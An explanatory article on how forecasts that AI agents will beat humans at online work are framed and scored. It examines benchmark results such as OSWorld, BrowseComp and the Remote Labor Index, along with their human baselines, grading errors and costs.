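# Forecasts that AI agents will outperform humans at online tasks by the mid-2030s: how they are made and how they have fared

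## What the forecast claims and how it could be judged

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, connected to tools such as a web browser so it can take a series of actions toward a goal. For several years, researchers, forecasting groups and companies have published dates by which they expect agents to be better than people at online work such as filling in forms, finding facts, buying things and operating web software. The dates run from 2026 to the second half of the century, with several in the mid-2030s. Forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve, but much of the spread is because they are answering different questions in similar words.

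### Agents and online tasks

An agent works in a loop. The software around the model, called its scaffold, passes the model the goal and the current web page, as text or as a screenshot. The model returns one action, and the software carries it out in the browser and sends back the resulting page. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer. The actions are simple. For *VeriWeb* (2025), a test of web research, the VeriGUI Team logged everything its human workers did as one of seven actions: left-click, right-click, drag, scroll, type, press a key, or state the result. Some agents only send queries to a search engine and read the text that comes back.

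An online task is any piece of work that a person does through websites or web software. Buying a printer cartridge is a short task. The buyer finds a shop, checks that the cartridge fits the printer, enters an address and pays, all within a few minutes, and can soon tell whether the right cartridge has arrived. A longer task might be making a table of every city that charges drivers to enter its centre, with the charge, the starting date and the measured fall in traffic. This would take a city official several hours, because the official must first find the cities and then collect figures from dozens of municipal sites in different formats. Missing one city would leave the table incomplete. The research tasks in VeriWeb are of this longer kind, and its workers needed an average of 272.5 recorded actions for each. Some tasks in *Mind2Web 2* (2025), another test of web research, are straightforward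 but extremely tedious, requiring visits to hundreds of pages.

### Four choices inside "outperform humans"

Nobody can check the claim that agents outperform humans online until its author has made four choices.

To be testable, the forecast must first specify which online tasks it covers. VeriWeb, by design, excludes shopping and emailing and tests only the search for information, so even a perfect score there would be little evidence that an agent could buy a printer cartridge online.

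Whether agents outperform humans also depends on which humans they are compared with. These could be casual web users, paid testers, professionals in the relevant job or the best people in the field. Mind2Web 2 gave each of thirty sampled tasks to three people who had neither written nor reviewed it, and admitted only people who had done well on two trial tasks. They were more careful than the general public, but they were not specialists.

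Limits of time, cost and equipment matter as much. People will do better with an afternoon than with ten minutes, and an agent that costs fifty times a human wage does not outperform people commercially. VeriWeb's workers could not use AI tools while recording their searches, or even the browser's find-in-page command, which most office workers would want.

Finally, the forecaster has to choose a success rate and a way of counting success. A strict score is the share of tasks completed in full, while a partial score is the average share of each task done correctly. The two can differ widely. If a task has four steps and an agent gets each one right 80% of the time, independently of the others, its partial score is about 80%, but its strict score is only about 41% (0.8⁴).

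Some forecasters do spell all this out. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments). One question concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI as broadly capable as people. The institute defined it with explicit, if debatable, numbers. To count as AGI, a commercial system must beat the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks of the job, in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

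Benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks on which developers compare systems, are often less explicit. A human baseline is the score that a stated group of people reached on the same tasks under stated conditions, but those conditions often go unreported. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 benchmarks for models that work with images and text. Only 49 report a human baseline, and just one of those gives the time limit its human testers worked under. The audit did not cover web benchmarks as a class, so they may do better or worse. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a 2025 reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, recommends that developers state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they had.

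### One agent, two verdicts

VeriWeb shows how much these conditions matter. The benchmark has 302 research tasks in fields such as finance, science and the arts. In one of the simpler examples, the agent must list all films that took more than $1 billion at the box office, find the one with the highest return, then identify its highest award and the city of that award.

The VeriGUI Team puts human performance on such tasks very close to 100%. It inferred this figure from how the answer key was made, without measuring it. Human workers produced the answers in sessions of one to two hours, reviewers checked them, and most answers passed after at most two rounds of revision. The inference is somewhat circular, because people who agree with a key written by people will score well whether or not the key is right. In a sample task about shipwrecks, the key gives the year the *Lusitania* sank as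 1906, the year it was launched, instead of 1915. The error does not change the final answer to that task, but it suggests that "near 100%" is generous even for people with plenty of time.

The team then ran a second comparison with a time limit. It recruited five more people, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and paid them $20 per task. They had 12 minutes for each of fifty tasks, ten from each of five levels of difficulty. The "deep research" agents, commercial systems that search the web and write up the results, took roughly that long. The participants did not fully complete any task. Their partial scores and those of three agents were as follows.

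| Partial score, % | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, 12 minutes | 47 | 40 | 15 | 6 | 1 | 21.8 |
| OpenAI o3, deep research, about 12 minutes | 75 | 63 | 8 | 7 | 0 | 30.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a browser, about 10 minutes | 78 | 31 | 16 | 5 | 3 | 26.6 |
| GPT-5 in a browser, about 10 minutes | 34 | 35 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 15.4 |

The o3 agent scores about nine points above humans who get 12 minutes and about seventy points below humans who get two hours. The comparison also depends on the choice of tasks and scoring. On Level 3 alone, o3 loses to the 12-minute humans. Under strict scoring, any agent that finished even one of the fifty tasks would beat them.

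The team sorted the tasks into levels by how well agents had done on them, which further complicates the comparison. Level 1 holds tasks that at least one agent had completed, and Level 5 holds tasks on which no agent had made progress, so agents were likely to do well at Level 1 and sure to struggle at Level 5. Still, people's scores fell in the same order, which suggests that tasks that are hard for agents also tend to be hard for people in a hurry. Each level has only ten tasks, though, so differences of a few points mean little, and the agents date from 2025 or earlier.

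### Stating and settling a forecast

A usable forecast attaches a probability to a date. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* considers one small online task, moving a finished article onto the newsletter platform Substack and a website. It gives a 10% chance that AI can do this to a stated standard by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by the middle of 2028.

The other common form is a median year with a range. Barnett (2020) posed the question *When will the first general AI system be devised* on Metaculus, a forecasting site where anyone can enter predictions, and it has since drawn some 1,900 forecasters. In December 2024 their combined forecast had its median at the start of 2032, with a 25% chance of a date before late July 2027 and a 25% chance of a date after early April 2043. Quoting only "2032" leaves out that range of almost sixteen years. For this reason AI Impacts' *How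 should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends quoting two points instead of a median, for example that experts give a 20% chance of full automation becoming feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

The year in a headline may be a forecast's most likely year or its median. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described superhuman AI arriving in 2027, and many readers took that as the date the group expected. The group later added a note that 2027 had been its single most likely year and that its medians were somewhat later. The median can fall after the most likely year when a forecast has a long tail of later dates.

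A forecasting question is resolved when someone rules on whether the event happened, and good questions fix the criteria for that ruling in advance. The Forecasting Research Institute's question about AGI resolves when more than half of its own panel agrees that AGI exists. *Will we develop Leopold's 'drop-in remote AI workers' by end of 2027?*, a question on the play-money market Manifold, has looser criteria. It concerns AI that could join a company much as a remote employee does. It resolves on the word of Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose essay described such workers, or, failing that, on the question writer's best judgement. Traders therefore have to predict a person's judgement as well as the progress of AI.

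Even with a benchmark threshold, the result can depend on the grader, which on VeriWeb is a language model. When the VeriGUI Team had two models grade the same agent, o4-mini, its average partial score was 26% with one and 21% with the other. A forecast question on whether o4-mini would reach 25% would therefore have resolved yes with the first grader and no with the second.

### Scoring

The usual measure for probabilities is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the forecast, written as a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives an 80% chance that an agent will pass some web test by the end of the year, and another gives 60%. If the agent passes, the first scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the second scores 0.16. If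 it fails, they score 0.64 and 0.36, so the more confident forecaster loses more by being wrong than they gain by being right.

The error is squared so that forecasters do best, on average, by announcing the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is p and announces q expects a score of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is lowest, and therefore best, when q equals p. For a forecaster who believes the chance is 70%, announcing 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, compared with 0.30 for announcing 100% and 0.25 for announcing 50%.

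Forecasters are well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events to which they give a 70% chance happen. Calibration is desirable, but a forecaster can achieve it without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose there are twenty questions, ten of which resolve yes. A forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. Another says 90% on ten questions, nine of which resolve yes, and 10% on the other ten, one of which resolves yes. That forecaster is equally well calibrated but has a better Brier score of 0.09.

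Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect record of predicting whether the sun will rise impresses nobody, so the fair test is to compare how different forecasters do on the same questions.

These rules work poorly for a single forecast about the mid-2030s. Nobody can score it for about a decade, and a 50% forecast will score 0.25 whatever happens. But one can score earlier parts of the same forecast as they fall due. The December 2024 forecast on Metaculus implied a 25% chance of a general AI system by late July 2027, so it will score 0.06 if no such system exists by then and 0.56 if one does. One can also check how the same people did on shorter questions, as Todd (2026) did for 18 months of AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

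### Where a date in the mid-2030s comes from

No major survey or tournament appears to have asked when agents will outperform people at online tasks and received an answer between 2033 and 2037, though several have asked similar questions.

The nearest match to this forecast is *AI Timelines*, a 2023 debate that Habryka arranged between three forecasters. He asked when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that people currently do fully remotely. Ajeya Cotra's median was 13 years, or about 2036, while Daniel Kokotajlo said four years and Ege Erdil said forty. This is a harder test than most online tasks because remote jobs include managing people and running long projects, and 99% leaves almost no room for exceptions. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, from 2025, Erdil shortened his estimate, putting the full automation of remote work about 20 years away.

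Barnett's question on Metaculus had its median in 2033 in October 2025. By 5 December 2026 Metaculus showed 29 April 2030. A copy of the question on Manifold has at some point shown an expected date of early 2036, but that figure is an average, which a few very late guesses can push well past the median. One of the question's conditions is a two-hour conversation in which judges try to identify the machine, and an agent could be excellent at web research and still fail it. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey asked about software tasks, which also differ somewhat from online tasks. The public's median for AI that completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time was 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters.

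Other forecasts for 2035 concern employment or how much people will use agents, rather than whether agents will outperform humans. Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* gives a median forecast of a 4% fall in overall US employment by 2035, but employment depends on employers and governments as well as on what agents can do. According to MEXC's *AI Agents Will Dominate Internet Activity by 2035, Hoskinson Warns Big Tech* (2026), the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson expects agents to handle most searches and online commerce by 2035. That could happen even if agents were no better than people at these tasks, because people might use an agent for shopping just because it is cheaper or easier than doing it themselves.

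A date in the mid-2030s is therefore best read as one that follows from several similar definitions. The date moves earlier, in some cases into the past, if AI only has to outperform humans in controlled tests with a time limit. For many forecasters it moves later if AI has to do everything a remote professional does, and the institute's experts put their median for AGI at 2050. Forecasters also change their dates in response to news. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) found that several of the well-known forecasters it followed moved their dates later during 2025, while all those who updated between January and April 2026 moved them earlier.

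Forecasters arrive at such dates in five main ways. Expert surveys ask many people the same questions and report the range of answers, which can depend heavily on who is asked. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that over half of the staff of the AI company Anthropic, but only 5% of US workers, expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by 2030. In tournaments and markets, participants commit to probabilities and gain or lose points or money when the questions resolve. Trend extrapolation extends a measured trend, such as growth in the length of task that agents can finish. Scenario models add assumptions about what might change the trend, above all AI that speeds up AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used such reasoning to forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will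 likely arrive in 2027. Industry statements come from companies, investors and analysts, and often give a date but no probability or criteria. Yiyou Sun, who helped build a test of agents on professional work, was referring to such statements when he complained, in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*, of predictions "everywhere" that agents would surpass humans in almost all jobs between 2026 and 2027.

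## How agents score against humans in controlled tests

On OSWorld, a widely used test of general computer skills, an agent narrowly beat the human score in December 2025, and by August 2026 the leading systems were 14 to 18 points above it. The best agents still complete fewer than half of the tasks on OSWorld 2.0, where a typical task takes a person well over an hour, compared with a couple of minutes on the original. A 2024 prediction that agents would pass people at computer use by the mid-2030s was therefore far too cautious when judged by the original test, but is still unresolved when judged by OSWorld 2.0.

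### How a test runs

An OSWorld task begins on a virtual machine, a simulated computer running Linux, perhaps with a slide presentation already open. The agent receives an instruction, such as "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please." It writes short Python commands to move the mouse and press keys. When the agent stops, a script compares the state of the machine with a target state. Epoch AI explains in its review of the benchmark that the script checks only the result, so an agent isn't penalized for using an unusual method. About 8% of the 361 tasks are deliberately impossible, usually because the program lacks the requested feature, and an agent passes these by reporting that the task cannot be done.

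WebArena, released in 2023, tests agents on tasks in a web browser. Agents work on private copies of a shop, a forum and several other kinds of site, and WebArena scores each task by checking the agent's answer, the address of the final page or the data stored on the site. Using copies keeps the test stable, because a live site may change its layout or block automated visitors. In the original tests, people completed about 78% of the tasks, and the best agent, which used GPT-4, completed about 14%. OpenAI's Operator had reached 58% by January 2025.

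BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests only how well an agent finds information. Each question has a short answer that is hard to find but easy to check, and the agent can search the open web for it. For the human baseline, people who had helped write the questions tried to answer one another's without AI. They could give up on a question after two hours, and did so about 70% of the time. OpenAI's deep research agent scored about 52% when the benchmark came out, so people have never led on BrowseComp. Scores are now close to the maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 91.5% for the model of the same name, released in September 2026, and R&D World (2026) lists 88.0% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 working alone and 93.3% for a team of agents using the same model.

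BrowseComp scores may overstate an agent's ability to do research, because the agent may come across the benchmark's own questions and answers while searching the web. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, call this search-time contamination.

### OSWorld, from under 10% to 90%

According to Epoch AI, the first agents to attempt OSWorld, in 2024, completed fewer than 10% of its tasks, and the best had reached almost 70% by the time of Epoch's review. The human baseline is 72%. In December 2025 a system that combined GPT-5 with Claude Opus 4.5 scored 72.6%, according to the trade site Aigazine. Claude Fable 5 scored 85.0% in figures R&D World collected in June 2026. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the benchmark team's official results, showed the same model at 86.0% in early August and a specialised system, Intelligence-Indeed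 Agent, in first place at 90.2%.

The 72% human score came from college students. Their median time per task was two minutes, but quite a few tasks took them fifteen. Epoch AI suspects that many of the slow tasks involved software the students had to learn as they went, such as the image editor GIMP. An office worker using familiar software would presumably do better. Nobody analysed why the students failed, so the 28% failure rate doesn't separate real mistakes from boredom, unclear instructions and faulty tasks.

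The students' 72% also comes from the original OSWorld, while the agents' 86% to 90% comes from OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version that the developers released in July 2025. They changed most of the instructions and checking scripts for that release, and had altered about another 10% of the instructions by the time of Epoch AI's review. Repairing a broken task raises the score of anyone who attempts it, so the true gap is probably smaller than it looks, and the system that scored 72.6% may not have had a lead.

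Most of the test's tasks are small parts of a larger job. The median task needs at least six actions, and only about 12% of tasks need more than twenty. One six-action task is to fill the background layer of an open picture with green. One of the longest, at 104 actions, is to mark a set of multiple-choice exam papers and enter the results in a spreadsheet.

Agents can also avoid much of the clicking that the test was meant to measure. Epoch AI found that an agent can do about 15% of the tasks by typing commands in a terminal, and can replace most of the mouse work in another 30% with commands and Python scripts. For example, an agent can fill the blank cells of a spreadsheet with a few lines of code, while a person would fill them by hand. This works well for such tasks but will not help on a website that offers only buttons and forms. The August leaderboard partly addresses this problem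 by listing Claude Fable 5's 86.0% in a category for models without a separate channel for running code. Models in this category may still use scripts, though, because Epoch AI saw earlier models without such a channel install scripting packages.

Many of the instructions are ambiguous, and the hardest part of a task can be working out what its author meant. One task asks for text boxes on three slides to be aligned right, centre and left. Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether this instruction was clear or hopelessly ambiguous, because "align" could refer to the text or to the box around it. A good assistant needs to guess well in such cases, but a model that guesses differently from the task's author fails even if it can use the software well.

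### How far to trust the scores

Epoch AI counted serious errors in about 10% of OSWorld's tasks. Some make agents look worse than they are. In one task, the agent is asked for rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the checker also requires a noon pick-up time, which isn't in the instruction. Other errors make agents look better than they are. In one of these tasks, a user complains that a spreadsheet's cells are too big, and the checker accepts any reduction in size, even to an unreadable 10%.

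Dong and colleagues measured how often benchmarks wrongly mark runs as failures. They examined 150 recorded runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures, going through each step by step with its screenshots. Two language models labelled every run independently. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the runs, including every run on which the models had disagreed, without seeing the models' labels. The researchers concluded that the benchmarks had wrongly marked 15.3% of the runs as failures, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.4% to 22.0%. In about two thirds of these cases, the agent had done the task but the checker rejected the result. In the rest, the task was impossible, such as an OSWorld task to report the battery level of a virtual machine that has no battery.

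The share of wrongly marked failures was 21.7% on WebArena and 17.5% on OSWorld. The researchers found none on WorkArena, whose checkers read records directly from a business database. The WebArena figure is based on five runs out of 23, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 42%.

Correcting for these errors would raise high scores only slightly. An agent that scores 86% on OSWorld fails 14% of the tasks, and if 17.5% of those failures were marked wrongly, its real score is about 88%. An agent at 50% would gain almost nine points. But the share of wrongly marked failures has probably risen since the audited runs, because tasks that nobody can pass make up more of the remaining failures as agents improve. Once an agent scores 90% on a test where a tenth of the tasks may be faulty, further gains would be weak evidence of greater ability. Dong and colleagues did not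 audit successes, so they could not estimate how many passes were undeserved.

The choice of tasks can distort a score far more than the checker does. *An Illusion of Progress?*, a 2025 study, introduced Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 everyday tasks on 136 live websites, and had people judge whether each agent had succeeded. Browser Use, a popular agent, had a reported score of 89% on an older test, WebVoyager, but scored 30% on the new one. Operator, the best agent in the study, scored 61%. The older tasks were partly to blame because they were easy to shortcut. A very simple agent that relied on Google searches could complete about half of them. These agents are now several generations old, and their scores are only of historical interest. But Browser Use's drop of almost 60 points between two tests of ordinary web use is a good reason not to read any single score as the share of online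 work that an agent can do.

WebGames, another test from early 2025, uses short browser puzzles to isolate particular skills, such as dragging objects or reacting in time. Models at that time could fail to operate a slider on a website even if they could write a decent report about the site. People solved about 96% of the puzzles, while the best model solved about 43%.

### Longer workflows

By mid-2026, OSWorld could barely distinguish one strong agent from another. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) describes a harder successor from the same research group, XLANG Lab, and its collaborators. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each, some 48 times as long as tasks in the original.

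In one task, the agent files an expense claim. It must follow a tutorial, operate an old-fashioned reimbursement website, read the right amount off messy receipts, trace the order through an email account and a bank account, and find the employee's details in an earlier report. Partway through, a new email changes what the claim should contain. The agent can resolve one inconsistency in the documents only by asking the user, whom the benchmark simulates with a program that knows a fixed set of facts. Other tasks include filling in a visa form and, on a hotel booking site, choosing a suite but stopping before the page for personal details. The benchmark runs its own versions of 31 web services for these tasks, so it mostly tests the kind of online work the forecasts are about, though it also includes video editing, music notation and other desktop work.

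The tasks are realistic, although only a small fraction came from interviews with working professionals. The project's own annotators wrote about 90% of the tasks after watching tutorials, reading documentation and trying out the software. Two people then completed each task from start to finish to check that it was possible and that the scoring was fair.

Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average, and a task counts towards an agent's strict score only if the agent passes all of them. When the benchmark appeared, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, had a partial score of 54.8% and a strict score of 20.6%.

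| System | Partial score, % | Strict score, % | Who ran the test, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49.5 | 13.0 | The benchmark's authors |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8 | 20.6 | The benchmark's authors |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9 | 32.0 | Meta, its developer |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3 | 31.4 | A company that co-wrote the benchmark |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6 | not listed | OpenAI, its developer, on tasks that need no internet |
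| Simular Sai | 73.0 | 28.3 | Simular, its developer and a co-author of the benchmark |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9 | 41.7 | Anthropic, its developer, with modified tasks and grading |

These figures come from Steel.dev, which tracks results from many sources. GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% happens to match the OSWorld score that narrowly beat the human baseline in December 2025, but the two scores measure different things. The 2025 score is the share of short tasks completed in full, while GPT-6 Astra's is the average share of checkpoints passed on long tasks. An agent could score 72.6% on the long tasks without finishing any of them.

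Steel.dev lists no strict score for GPT-6 Astra. The three other systems in its table with partial scores between 66% and 74% completed 28% to 32% of the tasks, so a rough guess for Astra's strict score is 30%.

Strict scores are far below partial ones, but with 27 checkpoints per task the gap would be much wider if agents passed or failed each checkpoint independently. Claude Opus 4.8 had a partial score of 54.8%, which would imply a strict score of less than one in ten million if checkpoints were independent, but it completed a fifth of the tasks. Agents get some tasks entirely right and go badly wrong on others. Opus 4.8's average partial score on the tasks it did not complete works out to about 43%, and Claude Fable 5.1's to about 62%.

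Whether partial credit or full completion matters more depends on the work. A literature search that is three quarters done is still useful, but a visa application in the same state has to go back to someone who will find the missing part. The two scores can also rank systems differently. Simular Sai is ahead of Claude Opus 5 on partial credit but behind it on completed tasks. In the paper's own runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored higher on partial credit when set to reason for longer (41.5% against 33.9%) but slightly lower on full completion.

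Comparisons between rows of the table need some care because the benchmark's developers have changed its tasks and grading since the first runs, and OpenAI reports results on only a subset of the tasks. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) noted in September that the official ranking had not changed since 25 June, so most of the newer numbers come from companies testing their own products. This seems to have made little difference for at least one model, Claude Opus 5, whose partial score was 70.6% in Anthropic's own test, 70.2% in the version that OpenAI cites and 68.3% in the test by the benchmark's co-author. Claude Fable 5.1's strict score of 41.7% is harder to assess because Anthropic changed the tasks and the grading. Without it, the highest strict score on the list is 32.0%.

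The strongest models of November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, are not on Steel.dev's list. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better computer use, and the new models are unlikely to do worse than the old ones. The strict score rose by about ten points between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, so a table made in a few months could look quite different.

According to *OSWORLD 2.0*, agents fail because they lose track of a condition given at the start, miss an email that arrives halfway through, guess when they should ask the user, or submit without checking. They seldom struggle with clicking or code. They spend less than 7% of their effort on finding and repairing their own errors. On the longest tasks, the strict score drops almost to zero even where the partial score stays high. Agents also still fail some tasks that people find easy, so difficulty for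 people is an imperfect guide to difficulty for agents. This is a problem for forecasts that rank tasks by how long they take a person.

### Time and cost

Agents are now often faster than people on these longer tasks. In a simulation of response times, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra needed roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol roughly 75, compared with a human median of about 96. However, Astra usually leaves the task incomplete, and the person who takes over may spend much of the time saved finding out what is missing.

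Costs vary more widely. Testing GPT-5.5 cost about $2,750, or $25 for each of the 108 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 cost about $36 per task. MiniMax M3, a Chinese model, cost about $2.40 per task but completed fewer than one in twenty. For someone who needs finished work, the more useful figure is the cost per completed task, which is the cost per task divided by the strict score. This was nearly $200 for GPT-5.5 and nearly $260 for Claude Opus 4.7.

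Simular's more recent agent is much cheaper. At $15.70 per attempt and a strict score of 28.25%, it costs about $56 per completed task. A person who takes 1.6 hours would cost the same at a wage of $35 an hour. On that crude measure, the agent is already competitive with many office workers in rich countries. The calculation understates the agent's cost by leaving out the expense of checking which attempts succeeded, but it also overstates it by treating every unfinished attempt as worthless.

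### Which human baselines agents have passed

Agents have passed the human baselines on OSWorld and BrowseComp by margins too large for scoring errors to explain, but both baselines are fairly low. OSWorld's came from students using unfamiliar programs on a version of the test that still had many faults. BrowseComp's came from people who could give up after two hours on questions chosen to be hard to answer. The OSWorld result is good evidence that agents can handle short, self-contained computer tasks at least as well as an ordinary user, but weaker evidence that they can match people who use the same software every day.

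Humans scored 78% on WebArena and 96% on WebGames, both well above the best agents in early 2025. Those results are too old to show where agents stand now, and given how much agents have improved on OSWorld since then, either gap may have closed.

Humans lead most clearly on long tasks. Two people finished every task in OSWorld 2.0 while checking it, so skilled people with enough time should be able to complete nearly all of them. The best agent scored 32% on the unmodified test and 42% on Anthropic's modified version. The human estimate is an inference, like the near-perfect human score that VeriWeb assumes for its research tasks. A random group of office workers with a deadline would do worse, but they would have to do much worse to fall behind the agents.

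## How agents do in realistic work and in use

OSWorld 2.0's annotators invented most of its tasks. Other tests use work that someone was paid to do, or copy the routines of real businesses. On three such tests, the top agents complete between 16% and 48% of tasks. Professionals still do better, but the scores are rising quickly, and on one test the best score almost quadrupled within a month.

### Freelance projects

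For the *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues gathered 240 paid projects that freelancers on Upwork had completed in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and was worth $200, according to Scale AI, a data company that built the test with the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. In one project, a client wanted a 3D model of an existing engagement ring with a different cut of stone, plus photorealistic images of it in two kinds of gold.

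Human evaluators compare the agent's files with those the professional delivered. The agent passes if its work is at least as good, judged by what a paying client would accept.

When the test came out in October 2025, the best agent passed six of the projects, or 2.5%. By June 2026 the record was 4.2%. "After six months we are still seeing less than 5%," Udari Madhushani Sehwag of Scale AI told Dunham for *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* (2026). Less than four weeks later, Claude Fable 5 held the record at 15.8%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that figure, along with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

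Some reports put Fable 5 at 16.1%. That score covers only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls interrupted the test, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, it would have scored 14.6%. The 15.8% figure corresponds to 38 passes out of 240, so the testers have presumably finished the run since. Anthropic has released two stronger Fable models in the meantime.

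Better models explain only part of the rise, because the testers also improved the set-up. Each agent had up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent criticised its work as a demanding client would, until the critic was satisfied or the budget ran out. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 had the same time limit and critic, so Fable 5's lead over them probably reflects the model itself, although its budget was $150 per project and theirs was $50. If Fable 5 spent its whole budget every time, each accepted project would cost about $950, including spending on rejected projects. The true cost is lower because many runs end before using the full budget. The freelancers' projects were worth about $600 on average, based on the total of more than $140,000 in Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*.

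Human judging is slow, so the Center for AI Safety also tried an AI judge, which it had calibrated on older models. The AI judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as human judges did. A judge needs to operate professional software well, and current agents often can't. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude, which a judge would notice only by opening the 3D file.

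Longer projects were no harder for the agents than shorter ones, which adds to the doubts about measuring progress by task length. Most of the projects are also quite unlike buying things or filling in forms online, and an agent could do both perfectly but still be unable to animate an advertisement. The index is therefore most relevant to forecasts about remote jobs as a whole, such as Ajeya Cotra's median of about 2036.

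### An exam for "almost all jobs"

Yiyou Sun and colleagues at UC Berkeley built *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) to test a prediction Sun had complained about, that agents would outdo people in almost all jobs by 2027. The exam has 1,490 tasks from 55 fields of non-physical work. More than 250 professionals contributed, mostly by uploading past projects that had taken them days or weeks. The tasks include turning a company's annual report into structured financial data, working out legal fees from a billing register and simulating how plastic fills a mould.

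A program scores the agent's output against a reference that the agent cannot see. It usually checks a basic condition first, such as whether a file opens without errors, and gives zero if the output fails. Otherwise, it measures quality. An agent passes only with full credit. A language model helps judge a minority of tasks, such as those involving video clips, by answering narrow yes-or-no questions.

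Three published results from this exam use two different kinds of score. In July 2026, PYMNTS reported that the best system, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's coding software Codex, had completed 26.2% of the tasks, and that systems averaged 2.6% on the hardest tier. In September, OpenAI listed GPT-6 Astra at 59.3%. The leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* shows that the first two figures are strict scores and OpenAI's is a partial score. The rise is much smaller when scores of the same kind are compared.

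| System | Strict score, all tasks, % | Partial score, all tasks, % | Strict score, hardest tier, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 26.6 | 47.9 | 2.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 34.2 | 59.3 | 10.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 38.2 | 63.2 | 15.8 |

The hardest tier has 38 public tasks, so a score of 2.6% means passing one task. Reported scores on this tier also differ by source. PYMNTS reported 8.6% for GPT-5.5 in Codex, while the results table in Sun and colleagues' paper lists zero for it and an average below 1% for all systems. The PYMNTS figures would fit a version with 35 hard tasks, of which the system passed three.

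The exam now has a second version, with 122 public tasks. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists GPT-6.2 Astra first on it at 47.5%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 at 46.9%. Some of the apparent progress comes from the change of tasks, since GPT-6 Astra scored 34.2% on the first version and 42.6% on the second. The same page lists Claude Opus 5 at 44.3% on OSWorld 2.0, under strict scoring with 500 steps. This is well above the 31.4% in Steel.dev's list, so the best agents may now complete almost half of the tasks on that test too.

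The prediction about almost all jobs has a year left, but it looks unlikely to come true if an agent must complete nearly all such tasks. That is a high bar, because the exam compares agents with experts on projects those experts chose and finished, and another professional in the same field might not get full marks either.

Money does not seem to be the main obstacle. On the first version, the small model GPT-6 Luna passed 25% of the tasks for a total of $21, or about 55 cents per task passed. Claude Opus 5.5 cost about $23 per task passed. Time wasn't the problem either, since fewer than 4% of the runs in the original study hit the five-hour limit.

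About three quarters of the Claude Opus 4.7 failures that Sun and colleagues classified came from misunderstanding the task or choosing a poor approach. The agent often lacked specialist knowledge and improvised a script when a professional would have used software made for the field.

### Business software

*AutomationBench* is closer to everyday online work. Shepard and Salimans (2026) based it on workflows common at their employer, Zapier, which sells software that connects other companies' apps. One task may involve a customer database, an inbox, a calendar and a messaging service. The agent must follow the company's written rules and ignore misleading records. It works by sending requests to simulated apps through their APIs, the channels that programs use to exchange data, rather than by clicking through web pages, and it has to find the right APIs itself.

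The benchmark has 600 public tasks, 100 each in finance, human resources, marketing, operations, sales and support. According to *AssetForge* (2026), which uses the benchmark to test its own training method, the agent has at most 50 turns, and a program then checks whether the right data is in the right places. The agent passes only if every check succeeds. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) explains that the benchmark also gives no credit for conditions already true at the start, so an agent can't score by doing nothing.

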